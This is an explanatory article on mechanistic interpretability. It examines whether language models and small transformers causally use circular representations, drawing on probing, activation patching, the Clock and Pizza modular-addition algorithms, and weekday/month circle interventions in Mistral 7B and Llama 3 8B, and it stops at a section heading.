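# Do later layers use circular, helical and onion-structured representations? The causal evidence

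## Decoding a representation and showing that the network reads it

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and produces another. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations, and they treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from its activations and the computations on them. They long worked on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a single direction in that space, and that the further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. They have since found other shapes. The days of the week lie in order around a circle, numbers lie on a helix, and some small networks store a sequence in onion-like shells of different sizes.

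A shape in the activations shows that the information is there, but not that the rest of the network uses the shape, or even the information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat this as a problem neuroscientists met earlier. Experimenters can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from activity in large parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those regions predicts how the person will categorise it.

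### The residual stream and probes

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, the transformer keeps one long vector, the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP, a block of simple units that works on each position separately. Both take weighted sums of the stream's entries as input (a linear projection) and add their results back to the stream. A component "reads" a representation when its input weights pick out the representation's directions in the stream, so that its output depends on what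 lies along them. Components that act after a given point are downstream of it.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works in only 64 or 128. Different information can therefore sit in different subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents) without interfering. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so the stream can carry much information that no later component uses.

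A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from the activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the quantity is decodable. A linear probe uses only weighted sums, so it reads the activations in roughly the way a transformer component does, but it is not part of the network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes three ways a probe's results can mislead. A probe for part of speech may be detecting word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A sufficiently flexible probe can score well on noise. Even when the property is present in the activations, later layers may not use it.

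In actual models, information can be easy to decode at a layer where changing it has no effect on the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a language model represents the expertise it has inferred in a conversation partner. A probe decoded this attribute most easily at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect, and the same change began to affect the output only near layer 36. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in vision transformers that count objects. Replacing some middle-layer tokens changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little count information from them. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that nesting depth, distance and the most recent unclosed bracket were all decodable at one position, and probing alone cannot show which of them steers attention to the matching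 bracket.

### How to intervene

Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by changing it and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour. An early version of this test, amnesic probing, removes the information that a probe has identified. Its inventors found in 2021 that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the task, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts.

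Activation patching is more selective. It takes three runs of the model, which *PatchLens* (2026) sets out for non-experts:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and note the answer, "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the patched activation carried information about the landmark that the rest of the network used. The two prompts share their grammar and subject, so the patch does not change those. The direction of the patch matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Putting a correct activation into a run that would otherwise give a wrong answer tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a wrong activation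 into a correct run tests whether the original was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a network holds two copies of a fact and needs only one, corrupting one copy does not change the answer, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network was not using that copy.

A subspace intervention replaces only part of an activation. In its simplest form the part is a single direction, given by a vector v of length one. Let x be the activation in the Colosseum run, q its coordinate along v, and p the coordinate along v in the Eiffel Tower run. The patched activation is then

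x′ = x + (p − q)v

and everything perpendicular to v stays as it was. For a plane, the experimenter applies the same correction along two perpendicular axes. The method is precise but not foolproof: Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer by waking a pathway that is normally dormant.

Mean ablation replaces an activation, or part of one, with its average over many inputs. The replacement carries no information about the particular input. Using the average is slightly better than using zero, because an activation of zero has no special meaning in a network.

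Finally, the experimenter needs a measure of the effect. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference compares the scores of two chosen answers, here "Paris" and "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most among the common measures because it responds roughly in proportion to changes in the residual stream. Probability does not, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. However, a patch that merely damages the model tends to lower the score of the answer the model previously favoured, which looks like movement towards the other answer, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

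### Multi-dimensional is not the same as non-linear

Much of the discussion of circles and helices has conflated the claim that a representation needs more than one dimension with the claim that it is non-linear. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, distinguished the two in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and admitted that his team's earlier definition had also conflated them. He uses "linear" in its mathematical sense, only for representations, of any number of dimensions, that meet two conditions: features combine by adding their vectors, and scaling a feature's vector changes the feature's intensity but not its meaning.

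A circle of weekdays can meet both conditions. Tuesday is a direction from the centre, a longer vector in that direction represents a more intense Tuesday, and rotating the vector leads to Wednesday. The circle doesn't fit on a line, because a point on it needs two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. But each coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations, so a linear probe, an attention head or an MLP can recover both. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call this property linear accessibility in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They distinguish it from linear representation, which only requires that the network store features linearly, even if recovering them takes a non-linear procedure.

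Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), who reported the weekday circle in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, agree in a footnote that their circles are linear in the sense that a low-dimensional flat subspace contains them. They use "non-linear" to mean only that this subspace has more than one dimension. They claim that the circle is irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with separate markers for each breed of dog. The coordinates of a circle are not independent, since knowing the cosine leaves only two possible values for the sine. But irreducibility describes how activations are distributed, so a circle could be irreducible even if nothing in the network reads it. Engels and colleagues list it as a limitation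 that their definition involves no intervention.

An onion code is non-linear in the stronger sense. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found one in small recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one token at a time and hold it in a single vector. These networks store all the tokens in the same directions and mark each token's position by its magnitude. Similarly, the digits 3 and 7 can be stored on one line as the number 3.7. Multiplying by a fixed constant can't recover the second digit for every pair, so you have to subtract the first digit and then rescale. In an onion code, no choice of direction isolates one layer of the onion, because every direction crosses several. Scaling also doesn't work as Olah requires, because a longer vector represents the same token at another position,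 not a more intense token. The onion code is therefore evidence against the view that linear subspaces can describe everything a network stores, whereas the weekday circle is evidence against the view that all features are one-dimensional.

### Seven points on a circle

Suppose a language model has to complete "Two days from Monday is". At the position of the word "Monday", a linear probe recovers the coordinates cos(2πa/7) and sin(2πa/7), where a is the number of the day, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. These coordinates place the seven days at the corners of a regular heptagon, about 51 degrees apart. The probe also works on prompts it was not trained on.

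This result fits at least three accounts of what the later layers do. They may ignore the plane and read the day from a copy elsewhere in the residual stream. They may use the plane but treat it as seven separate regions, each with its own entry in a lookup table, so that the circular order doesn't affect the computation. Or they may use the angle, and get from Monday to Wednesday by adding two sevenths of a turn.

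A network may contain a circular representation without using it. Engels and colleagues found circles of days and months in GPT-2, a small older model, but it solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems and 10 of 144 month problems. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) note in *Spokes, not a Ring* that regularities in the training text can produce this kind of geometry by themselves.

An experimenter can test whether later layers use the plane by moving the point in it from Monday to Thursday and leaving the rest of the activation alone. The answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday if the later layers use the plane, and stay Wednesday if they use another copy of the day. Engels and colleagues also mean-ablated the rest of the activation so that backup copies could not interfere. This makes the test more sensitive, but success then shows only that the plane is sufficient when nothing else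 in that activation distinguishes the days. To show that the network depends on the plane when the other copies are intact, the experimenter has to remove the plane and keep everything else.

The lookup table and the angle both predict Saturday when one day is swapped for another, so distinguishing them takes points between the days, where their predictions differ. An idealised component that uses the angle would give each candidate answer c the logit g·cos(2π(c − a − 2)/7), where the constant g sets the strength of its output. As the point moves from Monday to Tuesday, a runs from 0 to 1. The table shows how the logit of Wednesday minus the logit of Thursday changes along the way, for this component and for a lookup table of the same strength.

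| Position of the point | Component that uses the angle | Lookup table with seven regions |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.38g | 0.38g |
| A quarter of the way | 0.19g | about 0.38g |
| Halfway | 0 | border between regions |
| Three quarters of the way | −0.19g | about −0.38g |
| Tuesday | −0.38g | −0.38g |

On either account, the top answer is Wednesday in the first half and Thursday in the second half, so an experiment that records only the top answer cannot distinguish the two accounts. This limits what one of the better-known results shows. Engels and colleagues moved the point over a grid of positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, recorded the highest-scoring day at each, and concluded that the angle encodes the day. Seven wedge-shaped regions would fit the same result. Probabilities can also mislead. With g at 20, the component that uses the angle still gives Wednesday and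 Thursday probabilities in a ratio of about 98 to 2 at the quarter mark, so its smooth change in logits would look like a step.

Moving the point in small, equal steps and measuring a graded response does separate the accounts. Gupta and colleagues did this from an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured both the output and the residual stream at later layers, and found a step-like response that favours seven states. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, had seen smooth transitions when they steered the same model close to its output.

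### Four questions

The weekday example gives four questions that apply just as well to a helix or an onion code:

1. Is the structure decodable?
2. Does changing it change the output?
3. Does the output follow the geometry at points the model never produced?
4. Has anyone identified a component that reads it?

Decoding information from a representation shows only that the information is available. If intervening on the subspace changes the output, that is much better evidence that the network uses the information there, but the output could change just as easily whether a later component uses the angle or a lookup table.

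Activations at points between the familiar ones can test whether later layers use the geometry itself. If the network responds proportionally to a point a quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday, that is strong evidence that later layers use the angle, since a lookup table built for seven days would not be expected to respond this way. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may behave erratically simply because it never encountered such activations in training.

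The question about components is the hardest to answer, and Hu and colleagues explain why answering the others does not settle it. They distinguish causal relevance, which an intervention can establish, from causal role, the operation that a component performs. The same change in output can fit several accounts of that role. Other components may also react to the intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70 per cent of a disabled component's contribution.

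Path patching lets a change reach only one chosen component. It can separate a component's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later components. It can also distinguish a component that passes a signal on from one that only amplifies a signal already travelling by another route, which ordinary patching cannot do. For the weekdays, a full answer would require identifying an attention head or MLP whose input weights select the plane, and showing that its output turns by two sevenths of a circle when the prompt contains "two days".

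## Circles in small transformers trained on modular addition

Researchers have traced how a network uses a circular representation most fully in small networks trained on modular addition. Most of this work dates from 2022 to 2024. Each network has one or a few layers, was trained only on sums, and is small enough for a person to examine its weights.

Modular addition works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 plus 3 makes 1 because the count starts again after 12. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to P − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by P. There are only P² possible inputs, so an experimenter can test the network on all of them.

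### How the circles form

Networks trained on part of this table often show "grokking", in which they memorise the training pairs, fail on the other pairs for a long time, and then rather suddenly get those right as well. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) traced the late improvement to structured representations that form during training, which in modular addition are often circular.

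Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a network trained to add modulo P = 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The transformer has one layer, a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It reads "a b =" and answers at the equals sign. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these after about 1,400 passes through the data, but generalised to the rest only around pass 10,000.

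A Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Applied to the trained initial vectors (embeddings) of the 113 numbers, it showed that almost all of their structure came from six frequencies, where a wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the 113 numbers. The cosine and sine waves of one frequency together place the numbers on a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. At frequency 14, for example, adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of the way round. Later parts of the network made significant use of only five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so even here the embeddings contain a periodic structure that the network leaves largely unused.

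The circles formed well before the network's accuracy on new pairs improved. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output at different stages of training. From about pass 1,400, this increasingly worsened its answers on the training pairs. By then, the network was already moving from memorised answers to the circles. Weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights, later removed what remained of the memorised solution.

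More recent work studies why training settles on a few frequencies. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network, and which one dominates depends on their initial sizes and on how well their phases line up. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such analyses assume waves are the right description, because they break the weights into waves from the outset. It tries instead to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data.

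### The Clock algorithm

On a circle, addition becomes rotation. The network has the cosine and sine of wa and of wb, and it needs those of w(a + b). Rotating the plane by an angle β moves the point (1, 0) to (cos β, sin β) and the point (0, 1) to (−sin β, cos β). Any point (x, y) is x times the first plus y times the second, so it moves to (x cos β − y sin β, x sin β + y cos β). If the point started at angle α, it must end at α + β, and therefore

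cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network applies these identities. The algorithm has since acquired the name "Clock", and other researchers have claimed that large language models use it too. It runs as follows:

1. Look up cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb in the embeddings.
2. Multiply them in pairs and combine the products to get cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
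3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). By the same identity this equals cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder.
4. Add up the scores from all the frequencies.

The last step is there because a single circle separates the candidates poorly. At frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

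Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, so the output weights can store them. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies one input by another, which no weighted sum can do.

### Evidence for the Clock, and the step that stayed unclear

The evidence for step 3 is strong. Nanda and colleagues found that the matrix leading from the MLP neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. Along each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explains 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the MLP's activations.

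They then removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, and the loss (the penalty for wrong answers that training minimises) rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27. Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give about 4.73. When they kept only the ten directions, the loss halved. In a separate test, they deleted one frequency at a time from the table of logits for all input pairs. Deleting any of the five key frequencies did significant harm, while deleting any other did none. Deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70 per cent.

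The first of these tests shows that the output layer depends on the circle for the *sum*. The second edits the network's output, so it shows what that output consists of but not what any layer reads. Neither test changes the circles for a and b in the embeddings. The percentages also make the improvements look more important than they are, because the network was already answering almost perfectly.

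The multiplication in step 2 proved difficult to pin down. An attention head at the equals sign copies something from a, call it V(a), and something from b, V(b), with weights that add up to about one. Writing the weights as ½ + δ and ½ − δ, the head's output is

½(V(a) + V(b)) + δ(V(a) − V(b))

The value of δ turned out to be a wave in a minus the same wave in b, so the second term contains the products the Clock needs, such as cos(wa) cos(wb). Only two of the four heads supply these products, one for frequency 35 and one for frequency 52. The other two heads copy nearly the same V at all five frequencies and have opposite values of δ, so their products cancel and leave the sum V(a) + V(b).

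So for frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the MLP receives little more than the sum of two points on a circle and must compute the products itself. Nanda and colleagues showed that simple formulas built from such products approximate 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing these neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. But Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the neurons come to behave this way.

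### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. In Model A, they fixed the attention to always weight a and b equally, so it can add but not multiply. Model B had ordinary, learned attention. Both models learned the task and arranged the numbers on circles. They concluded that Model A uses a different algorithm, which they named "Pizza" because it works with points inside the circle rather than on its rim.

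A twelve-hour clock shows how it works. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the direction of 8, on the opposite side of the clock. Both pairs add up to 4, and in fact every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. To find the sum, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. In symbols, the coordinates of the midpoint are

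½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies at half the angle of the sum. The shared factor cos(w(a − b)/2) sets its distance from the centre and, when negative, puts it on the opposite side. The MLP has to double the angle and give the same result on either side. Absolute values can do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t for every t. These networks need only two neurons to compute an absolute value, because their neurons are ReLUs, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

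The two algorithms give candidate c these scores:

| Algorithm | Score from one circle |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Pizza | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| · cos(w(a + b − c)) |

The extra factor is a weakness because any two numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, whatever their sum. On the clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are indistinguishable because both pairs have this same midpoint. Using several circles helps, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

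### Telling the two apart

The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the same small change to either one has the same effect on a logit. The Clock multiplies the two embeddings together, so the effects generally differ. Zhong and colleagues measured the similarity of the two effects as 99 per cent for Model A and 33 per cent for Model B. They also measured how far the correct answer's logit depends on the difference a − b, on a scale where low values mean strong dependence. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

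In their most informative test, they kept a single circle in the embeddings and discarded everything else. Model A then answered 32.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. Model B's accuracy did not vary with a − b. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits that Model A produced from one circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

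The pattern of failures is better evidence than the successes, because Model A failed where the midpoint falls near the centre, and nothing about a lookup table would make it fail there. This evidence suggests that the two models use the same kind of circle, equally easy to decode in both, for different computations.

The algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. When Zhong and colleagues blended fixed and learned attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the learned share grew, and wider networks switched at a larger share. One very wide network with fully learned attention still learned Pizza. Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated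 curves.

### How the neurons double the angle

Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle, mostly by observing its inputs and outputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how it does so in transformers with fixed, equal attention. Most neurons deal with a single circle. Each has a preferred direction in the circle's plane, responds in proportion to how far the midpoint lies in that direction, and outputs zero when the midpoint is on the other side. Its output weights point in a direction at almost exactly twice the angle of its preferred direction.

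The preferred directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons resembles estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, which is numerical integration. With infinitely many neurons the sum would become

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle. Half the angle goes in on the left, and the Clock's score for candidate c comes out on the right. (The Pizza's extra factor only scales the result.)

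In the network they studied most closely, the real sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. They could also bound the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input, but these bounds were loose, at 48 to 70 per cent. Any bound below 100 per cent still means the explanation captures something about the weights. They trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron read from and wrote to the same frequency, and 82 per cent of the circles in those networks had errors below 10 per cent.

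This answers the two questions that were hardest to answer in the weekday example: which components read the circle, and how they respond to points between the numbers. A neuron's weights determine its response to every point in the plane, and that response changes gradually as the point moves, so the plane is not divided into 59 separate regions.

Clock-like logits do not prove that a network uses the Clock algorithm. Yip and colleagues found that the logits of their supposed Pizza network fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). Most of the neurons also respond weakly to a second circle at twice the main frequency, which raises the correct answer's score exactly where the midpoint is close to the centre. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such companion circles, but removing them from Model A only lowered its accuracy to 99.7 per cent. They suspected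 that weight decay had pruned the circles. They used a weight decay of 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01, which may account for the difference.

### Whether trained networks use the Clock at all

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a number below 91 from its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to candidates that lie close together on that circle, and a handful of circles leaves only one. They prove that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of P, and the counts in their trained networks fit this well. Networks that share this strategy could still multiply in different ways.

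In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in two models published by Zhong and colleagues, one described as a Clock and the other as a Pizza. In a Clock, these inputs should lie on the rim of a circle, at the angle of the sum. In both models, they were instead midpoints that filled a disc, as expected of a Pizza. Two dimensions explained over 99 per cent of the variance among neurons of one frequency.

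The measurements from the 2023 network partly support their view, since three of its five frequencies reach the MLP as plain sums. For the other two, the attention heads supply products, which is harder to reconcile with that view. The gap in gradients between Models A and B also needs an explanation. Learned attention may multiply but contribute only a small part of what the MLP receives. The disc is a finding about shape, and an intervention that removed only the products from the attention output would be a more direct test.

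Other architectures may differ. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined an image-generating model that had learned modular addition from images. In one of its MLP blocks, products of waves in a and b already dominated before the non-linear step, as they would in a Clock.

The dispute is therefore about where the multiplication happens. Both sides accept that these networks commonly place numbers on several circles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities that implement modular addition, which fits a Clock and a Pizza equally well.

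## Moving the point on the circle of days and months

The networks in the previous section were trained only on addition, so it is not surprising that they use their circles to add. A language model learns from ordinary text, and it might place the days of the week on a circle for another purpose, or for none. Engels and colleagues looked for such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then moved points around the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to test whether the models' answers changed to match. To their knowledge, nobody had previously found a circular representation of a concept with a causal effect in a language model.

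### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues searched for circular representations with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training penalises an autoencoder both for inaccurate reconstruction and for using many vectors at once. Two vectors are enough to span the plane of a circle, but nearly every point would then need both. The autoencoder gets a smaller penalty if it learns many vectors spread around the circle, so that each point needs only one or two nearby vectors. Neighbouring vectors point in similar directions, so Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary vectors by direction, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and inspected plots of the results. On artificial data with two circles in separate planes, this method recovered both circles almost exactly.

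In GPT-2 they sorted about 25,000 vectors from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and looked at roughly half of the groups. One group held the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and another the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B they looked at about 2,000 groups from layer 8, and only the days and the months stood out. Mistral's circles also had some points between the usual ones, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. They could not say whether such shapes are rare or their method misses most of them.

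### Two calendar tasks

Testing whether a model uses the circles requires a task where they would be useful. The weekday prompts have the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and cover every combination of the seven starting days and durations of one to seven days. The month prompts likewise combine the twelve starting months with durations of one to twelve months. A model's answer is the day or month with the highest logit.

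| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing evenly | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear circles but does no better than guessing on these prompts. It may still use the circles for something the prompts don't test, such as continuing a list of weekdays. Both larger models fail when the same kind of problem is written with bare numbers, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

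The errors that Engels and colleagues list in an appendix differ between the two larger models. Mistral 7B's wrong answers are mostly one step too early, by a day for 13 of its 18 wrong weekdays and by a month for 17 of its 19 wrong months. It gets every seven-day problem wrong. We would expect near misses like these if the model picks from answers arranged in calendar order, but a model that misjudges the duration would make them too. Llama 3 8B's errors look more like a preference for certain words. All 20 of its wrong weekdays are Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, often several days from the right answer.

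### Writing a new day into the activation

The intervention acts on the residual stream at the position of the starting day, one layer at a time. For "Two days from Monday is", a change from Monday to Thursday takes four steps:

1. Collect the activations at that position for all 49 prompts and find their five principal components, the directions in which they vary most.
2. Fit a linear probe that takes an activation's five coordinates and tries to return the point (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7), where a is the number of the starting day.
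3. Compute Thursday's point from the same formula.
4. Replace the whole activation with the average over all prompts, shifted just far enough for the probe to return Thursday's point.

In symbols, the new activation is

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(a′) − PWx̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation, W extracts the five coordinates, P is the probe, and P⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which turns a point in the plane back into five coordinates. The paper's formula has x̄ alone at the end of the bracket, which cannot be literally right because x̄ has 4,096 entries in Mistral 7B and a point on the circle has two. With PWx̄ in its place, the probe returns exactly the intended point.

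Nothing in x* comes from a run about Thursday. Because x̄ is the same for every prompt, only two numbers distinguish one day from another in the new activation. The model can still get the duration from the activations at the word "Two", which are unchanged.

Engels and colleagues misstate what they varied when they refer to the 6 or 11 other possible values of β, their symbol for the duration. They must mean the starting day or month, because the formula replaces the starting day and leaves the duration unchanged. The number of interventions is the same under either reading, since both quantities take seven values in the weekday task and twelve in the month task. There are 49 × 6 = 294 weekday interventions and 144 × 11 = 1,584 month interventions at each layer.

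They measured success by a logit difference, which is the score of the original correct answer minus the score of the correct answer for the new day. (The paper labels these two tokens with the symbol it also uses for the starting day, but only the answers make sense here.) In the example, this is Wednesday's score minus Saturday's, so a negative number means the intervention worked.

### What the later layers did

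If a patch erased the starting day and put nothing in its place, the model's scores would depend only on the duration. Each day serves equally often as the original and as the replacement, so the differences would cancel and the average would be about zero. The average can fall clearly below zero only if the later layers use the new day.

The later layers did respond to the moved point. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average logit difference for weekdays (old answer minus new) was −2.58, so the new answer was typically about 13 times as probable as the old one. This average includes problems that the model gets wrong without intervention, and it compares only two of the seven possible answers. The paper's error bars are also probably too narrow. They are calculated as if the 294 results were independent, but the patched activation depends only on the new day, so the results come from essentially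 49 distinct cases (seven new days combined with seven durations).

Engels and colleagues compared patching the circle with other patches. In one, they replaced the entire activation with the activation from a run about the new day, which sets a practical ceiling on the effect. In the early layers, patching the circle came close to this ceiling in both models and on both tasks. In another, they replaced only the five principal components with those from the new run. This usually had less effect than patching the circle, even though the probe's plane lies within the space spanned by those five components.

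The difference in how the two patches treat the rest of the activation explains that result. The circle patch averages it out, while the five-component patch leaves it as it was for Monday. If the later layers read the day only from the five components, swapping those components would work as well as swapping the whole activation. It works less well, which suggests that the later layers also read the old day from other directions.

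The effect of the intervention fades at around layers 15 to 17. In separate patching experiments, Engels and colleagues found that attention heads copy the starting day to the last position of the prompt in those layers, so changing the "Monday" position later has little effect on the answer. The circle is still present at that position in later layers, and their plot of Mistral's weekday circle shows it at layer 30 of 32. By then, the model has long since copied the day elsewhere and hardly needs that circle to answer.

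### Sufficient, but is it necessary?

Engels and colleagues wrote on their conference poster, "Yes, the circle is causal!" This is true in the sense that the circle's two coordinates are enough to move Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to the new answer when there is no other information about the starting day at that position. Whether the models depend on the circle in normal operation, when the rest of the activation is also present, is a separate question.

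Suppose again that the prompt says Monday and the experimenter wants to know how much the circle contributes. Three interventions would give different information:

| The circle's plane | The rest of the activation | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Set to Thursday | Average over all prompts | If the answer becomes Saturday, the circle is sufficient by itself |
| Set to Thursday | Left as it was for Monday | If the answer becomes Saturday, the circle outweighs any other copy of the day |
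| Average over all prompts | Left as it was for Monday | If the model can no longer answer, it depends on the circle |

The main experiments use only the combination in the top row. The five-component patch resembles the middle row, but it changes more than the circle and still falls short of the ceiling.

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues describe a test like the one in the middle row, as part of an alternative definition of a feature. Under that definition, a subspace represents the day only if swapping its contents between any two prompts, with everything else intact, always gives the second prompt's result. They did not make this their main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, and they wanted to discover features without one. If the model does have the backup copies that they averaged out, the circle would fail this stricter test on at least some prompts.

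So the experiments are compatible with a model that gets most of its information about the day from the circle, and also with one that uses several copies of that information, including the circle. The bottom row would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

### The autoencoder's plane

The probe also calls for some caution. It fits only seven days with five weights per coordinate, so it could come fairly close to a circle even if the days were in no particular order. A good fit to the twelve months is harder to get by luck, because the month probe has the same five weights. A useful control, missing from the paper's baselines, would be to fit the probe to the days in a shuffled order and see whether the intervention works just as well. If it did, the later layers would be using the identity of each day rather than its place on the circle.

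The plots partly address the worry, because the circle is visible in the top two principal components at many layers without any probe. The autoencoder addresses it better. Engels and colleagues trained it on over a billion tokens of general text, so the plane it yielded at layer 8 did not depend on the weekday problems. When they projected the activations from those problems into this plane, the days again formed a circle. They then fitted a probe using only the plane's two coordinates and repeated the intervention.

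| Where the probe was fitted | Average logit difference at layer 8 | After moving the probe to layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Five principal components of the layer 8 activations | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| The autoencoder's plane at layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8 the autoencoder's plane does slightly worse than the ordinary probe, as expected, since it was found without reference to the task. At layer 6 the ordinary probe fails completely. Its result of 0.029 is about what erasing the day would give, so what it wrote there apparently gave the later layers no usable information about the day. The autoencoder's plane works slightly better at layer 6 than at layer 8.

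Engels and colleagues cautiously suggest that the autoencoder may be finding features that are more "true", or at least more robust. That seems reasonable, because the ordinary probe can fit chance patterns in 49 similar prompts at one layer, and a plane learned from general text has much less opportunity to do so. However, this comparison covers one task in one model, and the plane comes from a single layer. It strengthens the case that later layers read this particular plane, but it uses the same kind of intervention, so it adds no evidence about whether the plane is necessary.

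### The angle or a lookup table

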